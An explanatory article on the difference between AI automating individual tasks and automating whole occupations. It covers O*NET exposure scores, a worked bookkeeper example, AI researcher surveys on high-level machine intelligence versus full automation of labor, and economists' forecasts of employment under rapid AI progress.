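# The gap between AI that can do tasks and AI that automates whole occupations

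## What separates automating a task from automating an occupation?

Automating a task means having a machine do one piece of work that people did before, such as adding up a column of figures. An occupation is automated when machines take over everything the job involves and employers no longer need anyone to do it. This is rare. James Bessen, an economist at Boston University, examined the 271 detailed occupations in the 1950 US census and found only one, elevator operator, that had disappeared by 2010 largely because of automation, as Charter's *What history says about the risk of AI automating jobs away* reports. Other occupations had disappeared for different reasons.

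People use "the gap" between automating tasks and automating occupations to mean two things. In surveys, AI researchers predict that machines will outperform people at every task decades before they can do every job, which seems odd because jobs consist of tasks. Historians and economists describe a different gap, the years between a machine becoming able to do some work and employers handing that work over to it.

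### Tasks, occupations and the machine's part

A task is one unit of work with a recognisable output, such as a reconciled account or a written reading of a scan. An occupation is a kind of job made up of many tasks that one person usually does together. Economists call such a set a task bundle when splitting it between workers would cost too much.

An occupation may be more than its tasks. In *GPTs are GPTs*, Eloundou, Manning and colleagues (2023) used tasks to produce the most widely cited estimates of which jobs AI could affect. They warned that a task list may omit unwritten skills that competent work requires, and that if occupations can't be broken down into tasks, their analysis "would largely be invalidated".

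A machine automates a task when it does the task without a person, and augments a worker when it helps someone who still does the task or checks the result. For example, a program that enters a supplier's bill in the accounts overnight automates the entry, but the same program augments a clerk if it only proposes the entry for the clerk to approve. Augmentation is more common than automation in the data used by *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (2026), which come from conversations with Claude, Anthropic's AI model. Of 17,925 pairings of an occupation with a task, 2,347 were labelled by how people used the model, 1,626 as augmentation and 721 as automation. These labels reflect what most conversations about a task looked like among one company's users, so they cannot show that a firm stopped paying anyone to do it.

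Augmentation does not guarantee that workers gain, either. Acemoglu, Kong and Restrepo (2025), in *Tasks at work*, give the example of a better drill, which makes a worker more productive only at drilling. If customers want little more drilling than before, such technology can lower the workers' wages. They therefore object to "augmenting technology" as a catchphrase and distinguish it from technology that creates new tasks for people, which in their model always raises those people's wages.

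### O\*NET and the exposure score

The main list for counting work tasks in the United States is the Occupational Information Network (O\*NET), which the Department of Labor sponsors. It covers 923 occupations and describes their work in more than 19,000 short task statements. These are grouped into some 2,000 detailed work activities, then into 325 broader ones and finally into 41. Occupation analysts supplied the first data, and surveys of workers and occupation experts now update them, according to *Data Sources and Limitations for Occupational Skills*. Under the rules in O\*NET's *Task Statements*, a task is "core" if it reaches 67 percent on relevance and an average importance rating of 3.0, and "supplemental" otherwise. The samples can be small, and some entries from August 2025 are based on the answers of 25 or 26 experts.

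O\*NET's page for *Bookkeeping, Accounting, and Auditing Clerks*, a large office occupation, lists 28 tasks, including reconciling bank transactions, processing payroll, and operating "10-key calculators, typewriters, and copy machines".

Most studies of AI and jobs still start from this database. It is free, lists individual tasks, and rates how important each one is, so researchers can combine judgements about tasks into a figure for the occupation. *AI and jobs* (del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues, 2025) points out that few other countries have anything as detailed. Researchers elsewhere often have to translate the American list into their own country's job categories.

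The figure they compute is exposure: the share of an occupation's tasks that raters judge AI able to do or speed up. Eloundou and colleagues set the bar at half the time. A task is exposed if a large language model, the kind of AI program behind ChatGPT, could cut the time a person needs for it by at least 50 percent with no loss of quality. Each task *i* gets a score β. It is 1 if the model alone would clear the bar, 0 if nothing built on the model would, and an intermediate weight δ if someone would first have to build more software around the model. The exposure of the occupation is then

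E = s₁β₁ + s₂β₂ + … + sₙβₙ

where sᵢ is the share of the job that task *i* makes up, and the shares add to one.

A hypothetical bookkeeper at a small plumbing firm illustrates how the sum works. Her 40-hour week consists of six tasks, each of which matches a task on the O\*NET list.

| Task | Hours a week | Could AI halve the time? |
|---|---|---|
| Enter receipts and suppliers' bills in the ledger | 12 | Yes, with software tied to the ledger |
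| Match the ledger to the bank statement | 8 | Yes, with software tied to the bank |
| Run the payroll | 6 | Yes, with payroll software |
| Write customers' invoices | 6 | Yes, with a chatbot alone |
| Find out why figures disagree, by asking plumbers and suppliers | 5 | No |
| Complete the tax forms and answer for them | 3 | No |

If only the chatbot counts (δ = 0), her exposure is 6/40, or 15 percent. If the tasks that need extra software count in full (δ = 1), it is 32/40, or 80 percent. At the customary half weight, it is 47.5 percent. The three figures differ only in the weight given to those tasks. Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi (2026), in *Who Counts as Exposed?*, found the same sensitivity when they rescored the whole database with seven newer models. Their scores differed from those of 2023 mostly on the tasks that need extra software, and they argue that the right weight for such tasks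 cannot be determined from data.

With the half weight, Eloundou and colleagues estimated that 80 percent of American workers were in occupations with at least a tenth of their tasks exposed, and 19 percent in occupations with at least half. In *AI Exposure Scores*, Lund, Euyang and colleagues (2026) describe a replication in which three later models applied the 2023 rubric and produced average exposures that differed by a factor of 3.6. They also note that O\*NET has no separate category for data workers, the people whose work is used to train AI systems.

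An exposure score of 80 percent, even if accurate, does not mean that a bookkeeper's job is 80 percent of the way to disappearing. Eloundou and colleagues deliberately did not separate automation from augmentation, and they added that technical feasibility does not guarantee automation. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues object that exposure scores also take today's way of working as given, although a powerful technology often changes the process and makes some tasks unnecessary without performing them.

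### Four dates

Four dates matter for any occupation, and people argue about how far apart they are. The bookkeeper and the years in the right-hand column are invented.

| Date | What has happened by then | The bookkeeper |
|---|---|---|
| Parity | A machine matches people on the occupation's main tasks | Year 0: software does the entries, matching, payroll and invoices as well as she does |
| Feasibility | A machine could do the whole job better and more cheaply | Year 7: it can also trace a missing receipt and handle the tax forms, for less than her wage |
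| Adoption | Firms use the machine widely | Year 18: most small firms keep their books this way |
| Remnant | The occupation has disappeared or shrunk to a remnant | Year 35: a few bookkeepers serve clients who want a person |

In this example, "the gap" could mean any of the six intervals between the four dates, including the 7 years from parity to feasibility, the 11 from feasibility to adoption, and the 35 from parity to remnant. Two people can therefore agree on every row of the table and still disagree about whether automation is fast. The researcher surveys cover only feasibility, so neither of their two milestones requires a firm to have bought the machines. The first, high-level machine intelligence, is reached when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than workers. The second, full automation of labor, is reached when every occupation is fully automatable.

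Feasibility can come after parity for technical reasons. At year 0 the software covers 32 of the bookkeeper's 40 hours, but the plumbing firm still needs its discrepancies explained, however good its invoices are. Many economic models treat tasks this way. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues compare production to a checklist on a car assembly line, where welding the chassis does not make up for missing brakes. The remaining tasks also tend to differ in kind from those automated early. For example, asking a plumber what he did with a receipt takes some knowledge of the plumber. The machine has to be cheaper than the worker as well as better, and whether it is cheaper depends on local wages. Nissan has used robots heavily in its Japanese factories and much more sparingly in India, where labour costs less. *Global Automation Atlas* (2026) rates each task country by country, and records separately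 whether the technology would replace the worker or assist her.

Even when AI can do a whole job, buyers will adopt it only if they find the change worthwhile and the law allows it. The plumbing firm may have years of records in an old system, or an owner with no time to move them, so software that is cheaper to run could still be expensive to switch to. And if the tax office required a named person to answer for the forms, the firm would still employ somebody, even if the software were better than the bookkeeper at every one of her tasks.

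These dates can come in a different order. After parity, the firm might give the remaining eight hours to its owner and an outside accountant. The bookkeeper's job would then end even though no machine had ever been able to do all of it. Something like this happens in practice. Bessen (2016), in *How Computer Automation Affects Occupations*, found that American occupations that use computers, even highly routine ones, have grown faster than others since 1980, and that part of their growth came at the expense of other occupations.

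### Why employment can rise on the way

As software takes over bookkeeping tasks, the number of bookkeepers can rise before it falls. Employment in an occupation, measured in hours, is the number of human hours each customer needs times the number of customers. Suppose the software cuts the weekly hours per firm from 40 to 16, with eight for the remaining tasks and eight for checking the software's work. Bookkeeping becomes cheaper, and firms that used to do without a bookkeeper may start to pay for one. If three times as many firms buy the service, total weekly hours rise from 40 to 48 for every original customer, an increase of a fifth.

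In general, if the price falls in proportion to h, the human hours needed per unit of output, and each 1 percent cut in price raises demand by about ε percent, then employment L is proportional to h^(1−ε). Employment therefore grows as machines take over more of the work whenever ε, the price elasticity of demand, is above one. This holds only while h is above zero, because once the work needs no human hours, more customers create no work for bookkeepers.

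Bessen's *Automation and Jobs*, which uses two centuries of data on American textiles, steel and cars, found that automation at first increased employment because demand was highly elastic, then reduced it once people had most of the cloth or cars they wanted. The effect on employment also depends on how much of the job is automated. Liu, Papanikolaou and colleagues (2025) contrast automatic telephone switching, which displaced operators and sharply cut demand for their labour, with a tool that files expense reports for academic economists. The economists spend the saved time on their other tasks, and demand for them may even rise.

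The National Academies' *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Work* (2025) reports that US employment in accounting, tax preparation, bookkeeping and payroll services doubled from 0.6 million to 1.2 million between 1990 and 2024, even as accounting software improved and despite a confident academic forecast of decline. That figure covers everyone employed in the industry, including accountants, but leaves out clerks who work for other businesses, such as builders and shops. Only 14 percent of bookkeeping, accounting and auditing clerks work in professional, scientific and technical services, the broad sector that contains accounting firms, according to the US Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Bookkeeping, Accounting, and Auditing Clerks*. The Bureau projects that jobs for these clerks will fall 6 percent, from 1,532,400 in 2025 to 1,446,800 in 2035, because software lets fewer people do the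 same work. It expects the remaining clerks to do more analysis and advising, and still projects about 144,100 openings a year as people retire or change occupations.

Software has automated many bookkeeping tasks, employment in the neighbouring industry has doubled, and official forecasters expect the bookkeeping occupation to shrink slowly. A prediction that AI will "automate bookkeeping" by a given year could refer to any of the four dates, and evidence that would confirm it for one would not confirm it for another. The open questions, for bookkeeping and every other occupation, are how long the intervals between these dates last and what determines their length.

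## How far apart do AI researchers put the two milestones, and is the gap real?

The dates for both milestones come from surveys led by Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts. In 2016, she and her colleagues wrote to 1,634 people who had published at two leading machine learning conferences, and 352 replied. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reports the results. A second round in 2022 drew 738 replies. For the third, in October 2023, the team wrote to people who had published at five conferences and in one journal, paid them $50 each, and heard from 2,778, or 15 percent of those they reached. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, October 2025) reports the results of the last two rounds.

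Each round produced a combined forecast for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) and another for full automation of labor (FAOL).

| | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers about HLMI | 259 | 461 | 1,714 |
| Answers about FAOL | 97 | 202 | 774 |
| 10 percent chance of HLMI by | 2025 | 2029 | 2027 |
| 10 percent chance of FAOL by | 2036 | 2050 | 2037 |
| 50 percent chance of HLMI by | 2061 | 2060 | 2047 |
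| 50 percent chance of FAOL by | 2136 | 2164 | 2116 |
| Gap between the 50 percent dates | 75 years | 104 years | 69 years |

(An appendix to the 2025 paper has 2138 instead of 2136 for FAOL in 2016. The 2017 paper gives both 120 and 122 years, which probably accounts for the two dates.)

The newest of these answers date from October 2023, and AI has advanced a great deal since. Grace ran a fourth round in 2024 and wrote in AI Impacts' *FAQ* in October 2025 that its results were "coming soon", but none had appeared by June 2026. The 2023 round is still the latest large expert survey cited in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review from April. There are newer panels. In spring 2026, the median expert in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gave 2050 for artificial general intelligence,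 but that definition combines occupations with tasks, so the forecast can't be used to measure a gap between them.

### The wording of the two questions

The survey defines HLMI as the point when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". It defines an occupation as fully automatable when unaided machines can do it better and more cheaply than human workers. Full automation of labor (FAOL) arrives when that is true of all occupations, so that for any of them "machines could be built to carry out the task better and more cheaply". For both milestones, respondents had to "think feasibility, not adoption" and ignore work where being human is an advantage in itself, such as sitting on a jury.

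The survey's two questions are only about feasibility, so by its definitions slow adoption cannot explain the gap between the two milestones, even if it explains the history of other technologies.

Even the April 2026 review, written by specialists, describes FAOL as requiring "economic deployment" as well as capability, a reading the instruction rules out. Some respondents may have made the same mistake, because "full automation of labor" sounds like something that happens in workplaces. In the questionnaire for AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022), half of the people asked about FAOL had to say how likely it was that full automation "will happen" within 10, 20 or 50 years, whereas the matching HLMI question was about whether HLMI "exists". Only the other half, who gave years for set probabilities, saw a second reminder, a few lines above the question, to consider feasibility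 and not adoption.

### Does "every task" include every job?

The gap looks like a contradiction because of a short argument:

1. Once HLMI exists, machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people.
2. A job is a task, or a set of tasks, and nothing more.
3. So once HLMI exists, machines can do every job better and more cheaply than people, which is FAOL.

If this is right, FAOL cannot come after HLMI, so the chance of FAOL by any given year must be at least as high as the chance of HLMI. FAOL could come earlier, since some tasks are not part of any job. The survey's designers seem to have accepted this argument. The 2017 paper calls the FAOL question "logically similar" to the HLMI one and lists it as another framing of the same forecast. The 2022 questionnaire puts the FAOL questions under the title "HLMI via jobs", and the definition of FAOL refers to an occupation as "the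 task".

The second premise is the weakest. If "task" means only a single piece of work, such as one reconciled account, a machine might beat people at each task separately and still lose to them on the whole job. For example, a bookkeeper might need $60 worth of time to learn how the plumbing firm works, then $40 worth for each of her six tasks. Hiring a person for one task alone would cost $100, but the bookkeeper learns the firm only once and does all six for $300. A machine that has to learn the firm again for every task, at a total of $70 per task, would be cheaper than a person hired for any one task but would cost $420 for the whole job. On this narrow reading, HLMI would have arrived, at least in bookkeeping, but FAOL would not.

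A defender of the argument can reply that "every task" includes running the firm's books for a month, choosing what to do next, and remembering what you learned on the last job. If the machine can't do these more cheaply than the bookkeeper, then HLMI hasn't arrived either. This seems to be the right reading of the definition, but respondents had only a few minutes and may not have read it that way.

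The split between tasks and jobs also shows up for a single occupation, so it doesn't depend on the word "all". Respondents in 2023 gave even odds that a machine could, within 19 years, run a machine learning study and write it up to the standard of a leading conference. Yet they put the even-odds date for the occupation "AI researcher", a job they know well, later than the date for HLMI, which covers "every task". The 2016 answers had the same order, with HLMI 45 years away and AI researcher 80 to 124 years away, depending on where respondents had studied as undergraduates.

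Other evidence suggests a smaller gap. AI Impacts asked some respondents to assume that HLMI exists and to say how likely it was that machines vastly better than humans "at all professions" would follow. The median answer in 2023 was 10 percent within two years and 60 percent within thirty, even though this milestone is more demanding than FAOL. Medians can't simply be added together, so these answers don't refute a 69-year gap. But they give little sign of a settled belief that full automation of occupations will come most of a century after AI can do the tasks.

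### What else differed between the two groups

Grace and colleagues write of the gap, "We do not know what accounts for this". They call it a framing effect to the extent that the two questions refer to the same event, and they point to two differences in how the questions were set up. In the preprint of the same paper, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) listed more possible explanations, including the adoption reading and the possibility that respondents thought of physical work when asked about occupations but not when asked about tasks.

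Nobody answered both questions. In 2023, 1,714 people gave usable answers about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) and 774 others about full automation of labor (FAOL), so no individual gave contradictory dates. But the survey software assigned the questions at random, so groups this large should hold similar views. The smaller group makes the FAOL date noisier. In 2023 that date differed by about six years between authors from the two original conferences and everyone else, while the HLMI date differed by about three months. Noise of that size can't produce a gap of 69 years or more in the same direction in three surveys in a row.

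**The promise of no disruption.** Only the people asked about HLMI were told to assume that science continues "without major negative disruption". Perhaps the others allowed for wars, pandemics or a ban on AI research. Some arithmetic shows how much they would have had to allow for. Let d be the chance that a disruption stops progress by a given year. If HLMI brings FAOL with it, and the disruption is unrelated to the pace of AI, then

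chance of FAOL ≥ chance of HLMI × (1 − d)

In *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, Adamczewski (2024) reran the original method on the 2023 data and found a 20 percent chance of FAOL by 2051, when the chance of HLMI had already passed 50 percent. For a halt in AI research to explain this gap, respondents would have had to give it a probability d of at least 0.6 by 2051, since 0.2 ≥ 0.5 × (1 − d). A disruption that only slowed research would have to be even more likely. A few respondents may expect this, but it is hard to believe that the group as a whole does, and I know of no answers elsewhere in the survey that suggest it.

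In the 2022 questionnaire, people asked about HLMI got that question on the first page, while those asked about FAOL had to answer related questions first. They estimated when four occupations would become automatable: truck driver, surgeon, retail salesperson and AI researcher. They then named an existing occupation that they thought would be "among the final ones" to become automatable, and estimated a year for that too. FAOL can't come before the last occupation, so a consistent answer had to be at least as late as the year they had just given. The estimates for the last occupation and FAOL also moved together between 2022 and 2023. Among people who gave years for set probabilities, the trimmed average for an even chance fell by 32 years for the last occupation and 38 for FAOL, compared with 12 for HLMI.

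This explanation seems the most promising because it accounts for what people had in mind. Someone who reads "every task" may picture ordinary tasks, while someone who has just named the hardest job to automate will picture that job. It can't fully explain the gap, because respondents already dated the automation of AI researchers later than HLMI, and they did so before they had to think of the last occupation to be automated. It also doesn't show that the later date is wrong. "Every task" includes the hardest task, and the prompt may have reminded one group of something the other overlooked.

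**Physical work.** The survey answers don't fit well with the idea that the gap exists because robots might lag far behind software and "occupation" might bring manual work to mind more readily than "task" does. Respondents expected an even chance of a machine wiring a new house within 17 years, sooner than HLMI. When they named the last job to be automated, the largest group of answers, 91, fell under computer and mathematical occupations, followed by 77 in the sciences, 56 in healthcare, 49 in management and 39 in the arts, entertainment and media. Most of these are desk jobs, and many resemble the respondents' own.

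### How hundreds of answers become one date

Part of the gap comes from the way the researchers combine the answers. Each respondent gives three points, for example a 10 percent chance in 5 years, 50 percent in 20 and 90 percent in 50. The researchers fit a gamma distribution to these points, which gives a smooth curve that rises from zero towards 100 percent. Only two numbers set the curve's shape, so it can't always pass through all three points. Adamczewski found that some of the fits were poor, but the combined forecast barely changed when he used curves that pass through all three.

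The averaging matters much more. For each future year, the researchers average all respondents' probabilities, and the headline date is the year that average crosses 50 percent. In the 2023 data, they recorded "never" as 100,000,000 years.

Take ten invented respondents who all start with the same view: an even chance within 30 years, with the remaining doubt halving every 30 years after that. Each is 75 percent sure by year 60 and 87.5 percent sure by year 90. The mean crosses 50 percent in year 30. Now let k of the ten change their minds and put the even chance 1,000 years away, with a curve of the same shape. The combined date is the year t at which

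(10 − k)/10 × (1 − 2^(−t/30)) + k/10 × (1 − 2^(−t/1000)) = 1/2

| Respondents who say 1,000 years | Combined 50 percent date | Middle respondent's date |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Year 30 | Year 30 |
| 1 | Year 35 | Year 30 |
| 2 | Year 42 | Year 30 |
| 3 | Year 52 | Year 30 |
| 4 | Year 70 | Year 30 |
| 5 | Year 112 | Between 30 and 1,000 |

Three late answers out of ten delay the date when the mean reaches 50 percent by 22 years. Four delay it by 40 years, even though the other six people have not changed their forecasts. The late group adds almost nothing to the mean for a century, so with four late answers, the other six must be 80 percent sure before the mean reaches that level. It hardly matters how late the late answers are. If those four people had said "never", the date would be year 78 instead of year 70.

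The real FAOL answers have roughly this shape. For 2080 and 2100, Adamczewski found one large cluster of respondents with probabilities near zero and another with probabilities near one. The HLMI answers were not so strongly split. The FAOL date of 2116 therefore falls between the two clusters and matches few respondents' opinions. Half of the respondents were asked only about dates up to 50 years ahead, or 2073, so their probabilities for later years come from fitted curves.

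Averaging doesn't create the gap, though. It is there in the raw answers from 2023, before anyone fitted a curve or took a mean.

| Median answer in 2023 | HLMI | FAOL |
|---|---|---|
| Years until a 10 percent chance | 5 | 40 |
| Years until a 50 percent chance | 20 | 70 |
| Years until a 90 percent chance | 50 | 100 |
| Chance within 10 years | 10 percent | 0 percent |
| Chance within 20 years | 30 percent | 2 percent |

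The median date by which respondents gave FAOL an even chance was 50 years later than the median date for HLMI. The averaging method can widen this gap, but respondents did give very different answers to the two questions.

### An effect of wording that nobody disputes

The rows of that table come from two versions of each question. Half of the respondents gave years for set probabilities, and the other half gave probabilities for set years. AI Impacts calls these the fixed-probabilities and fixed-years framings. The answers to either version are points on a curve of probability over time, and a consistent forecaster would give the same curve for both.

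Respondents gave different dates depending on how the question was asked. In 2023, people asked for the year when high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) would have a 50% chance of existing put it 17 years away. Answers from people asked for the probability of HLMI by fixed years implied 34 years. Asking about fixed years also produced later dates in 2016 and 2022. Nobody knows which version is more accurate, so the survey's headline date of 2047 gives them equal weight.

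The two versions are logically equivalent, so the change of format should have made no difference, but it moved the date by 17 years. That makes it easier to believe that a change from "task" to "occupation", together with different preliminary questions, could move it by several times as much. It also weakens any reading of the survey that treats 2047 as the researchers' real opinion and 2116 as an accident.

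AI Impacts also asked respondents how far their own research area had come towards human-level ability since they entered it. Extending each person's rate of progress in a straight line gave a median of 19 years, close to the 24 years for HLMI and far from the 93 for FAOL. But research areas such as speech recognition are more like tasks than jobs, so if jobs are harder to automate because of what they involve beyond their tasks, this method wouldn't capture that difficulty either.

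Adamczewski treats HLMI and FAOL as two framings of one question and merges them with equal weight, which gives a 50% chance by 2073. He does so partly because most readers never learn that there is a second date. Of the seven academic works he found that cited either date from the 2023 survey, six gave only HLMI and one gave both. Merging also prevents people from picking whichever date they prefer. However, if the two groups understood the questions differently, 2073 averages answers about different things and may not be anyone's forecast of either.

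The gap recurs in every published round and remains without the averaging. It is much weaker evidence that researchers expect seventy years to pass between machines that can do all tasks (high-level machine intelligence, or HLMI) and machines that can do all jobs (full automation of labor, or FAOL), because AI Impacts never asked anyone for both dates. A better test would ask the same people both questions in random order, with the same assumption about disruption and the same examples beforehand. If the gap shrank to a few years, it was mostly a result of the wording. If people who had just dated HLMI still put FAOL decades later, the surveyors could ask them what they thought was left to automate.

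## What do forecasters expect to happen to work if AI advances quickly?

The AI Impacts surveys asked only when machines could do the work, so they can't show how soon jobs would change. To find that out, researchers have to ask about employment assuming a given level of AI ability. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) did this in a survey run between October 2025 and February 2026. The final sample included 69 economists, 52 people who work at AI companies or on AI policy, 38 superforecasters (people with strong records in forecasting tournaments) and 401 members of the public. The survey took about eight hours, and only 3 percent of the 4,866 invited experts finished it.

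Participants forecast the US economy in 2030 and 2050, first taking everything into account and then under three scenarios for AI progress by the end of 2030: slow, moderate and rapid. In the rapid scenario, no freelance software engineer, customer service worker, paralegal or administrative worker, such as a bookkeeper, can outperform AI. AI agents can run a publishing house as well as a highly competent chief executive. Robots can repair the plumbing while doing the dishes in any home in the world. An ability counts only if the AI is about as reliable as a professional and costs no more than the professional's pay for the same time.

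Karger and colleagues told participants that the scenarios describe capabilities, and that regulation, social norms or slow integration could delay their use. In the rapid scenario, automating most occupations is therefore feasible by the end of 2030, but the scenario does not specify what happens afterwards. The scenario is close to full automation of labor (FAOL), except that people still set the high-level vision.

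### Why hold capability fixed?

Suppose Ana and Ben both expect 58 percent of American adults to be in the labour force in 2050, either working or looking for work. Both think the rate would be 60 percent without rapid AI progress. Ana gives rapid progress a 10 percent chance and thinks it would cut the rate to 40 percent. Ben gives it a 50 percent chance but thinks it would cut the rate only to 56 percent.

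Ana: 0.1 × 40 + 0.9 × 60 = 58

Ben: 0.5 × 56 + 0.5 × 60 = 58

Ana and Ben have the same overall forecast, but Ana expects capable machines to displace a third of the workforce within twenty years and Ben expects them to displace hardly anyone. This difference shows only in their forecasts for the rapid scenario. Those forecasts take the machines' abilities as given, so they depend on how fast firms use the machines, whether displaced people find other work, and what governments do. Workforce participation could hold up because firms adopt the machines slowly, or because new jobs appear as fast as firms automate old ones.

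The difference between scenarios is also not purely an effect of AI. Karger and colleagues acknowledge that a world with rapid AI progress would probably differ from one with slow progress in other ways too.

### Growth and participation

In 2025, 62.6 percent of American adults were in the labour force, and the economy had grown by about 2.4 percent a year over the previous five years. The table gives each group's median forecasts for 2050. Growth is the yearly average for 2045 to 2049.

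| | Growth, overall forecast | Growth, rapid scenario | Participation, overall forecast | Participation, rapid scenario |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.5% | 58.3% | 55.0% |
| AI industry and policy experts | 3.0% | 5.3% | 60.0% | 54.0% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 4.0% | 58.2% | 54.6% |
| General public | 2.8% | 4.5% | 60.0% | 57.7% |

Twenty years after machines become able to do most jobs as cheaply as people, the median economist expects labor force participation to be about seven-eighths of what it is today. Some of the fall would happen anyway as the population ages. To estimate AI's share, Karger and colleagues compared the rapid scenario with the slow one, in which economists expect 59.2 percent participation. The difference is 4.2 points, or about 11 million of the roughly 270 million people aged 16 and over, which they round down to 10 million lost jobs. Even in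 the slow scenario, economists expect lower participation than the Congressional Budget Office, which projects about 62.2 percent in 2050, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026), a summary of the paper for general readers.

The 55 percent figure is uncertain. It is the median of about 60 answers, weighted because the sample had too few experienced economists and too few from North America. Without the weights, the median was 58 percent. The economists were also very unsure of their own answers, typically giving a range from 45.5 to 61 percent for the rapid scenario.

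In the rapid scenario, economists expect workers' share of economic output to fall from about 55 percent to 45 percent by 2050, while unemployment reaches only 6 percent. People could keep their jobs and still receive a smaller share of what the economy produces, a change that labor force participation doesn't measure.

The most direct forecast of the diffusion lag, the time between a technology being available and being widely used, is of the share of work hours in which people use generative AI. Economists put this share at 3.35 percent in 2024 and expect 10.1 percent in 2030. In the rapid scenario, they expect 24.2 percent in 2030 and 62 percent in 2050. AI in that scenario can already outperform every bookkeeper by 2030, but people would still do three quarters of their work without it that year and more than a third in 2050. Superforecasters expect people to do two thirds of their work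 without it in 2050. The measure understates how much firms would use AI because it leaves out work that machines do entirely alone.

The economists' most common reason for expecting so little change in growth was that AI would spread slowly and unevenly. Many compared it to electricity, cars and personal computers, which took decades to raise productivity. Others cited shortages of energy and chips, trade wars and an ageing population. One economist wrote, "Power plants and robots need to be built first".

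### Did the forecasters take the scenario literally?

Even if AI advances rapidly, economists expect white-collar workers to make up about 20 percent of the labour force in 2050, the same as today. They expect blue-collar jobs to shrink from 13 to 8 percent and care and service jobs to grow to 57 percent. The white-collar forecast is hard to reconcile with the scenario, in which AI does office work better than people by 2030. Economists may think that firms will keep their office staff for decades anyway, or that office workers will move into new kinds of office work. They may instead have pictured a weaker AI than the scenario describes.

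Karger and colleagues found some evidence that participants departed from the scenario, and those who did usually imagined faster progress in cognitive work and slower progress in robotics. This would help explain the forecast growth in care work, but it makes the white-collar forecast even stranger. The researchers also suspect that the survey anchored people to the past by displaying historical data prominently next to each question.

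The answers changed little when a different sample, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), took a shorter version of the survey in February 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute surveys this group of computer scientists, economists, AI company staff and policy researchers every month. The median economist on the panel gave the rapid scenario a 20 percent chance, twice the figure in the main survey, but expected the same 55 percent participation if it happened. Computer scientists expected 50 percent, and a quarter of them expected 30 percent or less. They may expect lower participation because they know AI better and take its abilities more seriously, or because they know less about how labour markets adjust. The survey can't show which explanation is right.

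Karger and colleagues also used their data to test Cunningham's 2025 claim that people disagree about AI's economic effects mainly because they disagree about how good AI will become. Disagreement about what would happen within a scenario accounted for 39.7 percent of the variation in economists' forecasts of 2050 participation, while disagreement about which scenario would happen accounted for 0.2 percent. Most of the rest was each economist's own uncertainty.

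The calculation treats slow and moderate progress as one scenario, so some disagreement about capability could show up as disagreement about effects. This is probably a small problem, because the economists' median forecasts for the two differ by only 2.2 points, while the standard deviation of the forecasts is 6.7. A harder problem is that two forecasters can both accept the phrase "rapid progress" but imagine AI with very different abilities. If that happened, Cunningham could still be partly right.

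### What a date for AGI leaves out

In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked the panel for the year in which most panellists would agree that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists, assuming this happens before 2100. The median expert said 2050 and the median superforecaster said 2047. The median expert thought there was an 80 percent chance of it happening before 2100, so their overall chance reaches 50 percent when the conditional forecast reaches 62.5 percent (0.5 ÷ 0.8). That is about halfway between the expert's 50 percent date of 2050 and 75 percent date of 2065, which puts it in the late 2050s.

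The definition of AGI is much less demanding than that of FAOL in most respects.

| | AGI in the 2026 panel | FAOL in the AI Impacts surveys |
|---|---|---|
| Occupations | Every primarily non-physical occupation | Every occupation |
| Work within each | At least 90 percent of the useful non-physical tasks | All of it |
| Quality | Better than a worker at the 90th percentile | Better than human workers |
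| Cost | Up to five times the cost of human labour | Less than human labour |

AGI could therefore exist before any occupation is fully automatable. Suppose a system did everything a plumbing firm's bookkeeper does except complete and take responsibility for the tax forms, which take 3 of her 40 hours. It would cover 92.5 percent of her working time and could count towards AGI, even if it cost five times her wage. At that price the firm would have no reason to buy it, and would still need someone to do the taxes. The plumbers' own jobs wouldn't affect whether the system counted as AGI. The requirement for AGI is stricter than the one for full automation only on quality, since a machine could be better and cheaper than the typical bookkeeper without being better than the best tenth.

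Most panellists also have to agree that AGI exists, so the question is partly about other experts' opinions. Similarly, economists' average forecast of 14 percent for the rapid scenario is the chance that a panel in 2030 would choose it as the best match. Such answers are easy to misreport. Readers of the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* found an error in how the institute had framed one of these questions, and it revised the report.

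Some individuals have published much earlier dates than the panel's median. The writer Benjamin Todd argued in March 2025 for a significant chance of AGI by 2030. *AI 2027*, a scenario published that year, had AI taking off even sooner, and its authors now estimate that events have moved 70 to 90 percent as fast as they described. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, suggested in 2025 that AI could raise unemployment to between 10 and 20 percent within five years. The median economist expects 6 percent unemployment in 2030, even with rapid AI progress. Amodei's forecast requires both rapid gains in AI capability and a very short lag before they affect employment, so someone could accept his view of the technology but reject his view of unemployment.

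### How the forecasts have done so far

Forecasters have mostly underestimated how quickly AI's abilities would improve. *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compares 18 months of predictions, including Todd's own, with what happened. He had expected AI to score 32 percent on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026 and 97 percent by 2030. It reached 94 percent in September 2026. In a December 2024 survey of over 1,000 AI researchers, posted by AI Impacts, the median answer was that AI would not solve an open problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems until about 2054. By Todd's account, AI seems to have solved one of the prize problems in September 2026 and had solved hundreds of other important open problems by October. The median expert in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), the panel's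 first report, was closer but still cautious, giving a 60 percent chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem, or substantially help to solve one, by 2040.

Forecasters even underestimated how quickly AI would improve at forecasting. ForecastBench compares how accurately AI systems and superforecasters predict events. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* reports that in early 2026, the median superforecaster on the panel expected AI to overtake superforecasters in 2028, while the median expert expected this in 2030. AI had probably caught up with superforecasters by that summer, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*.

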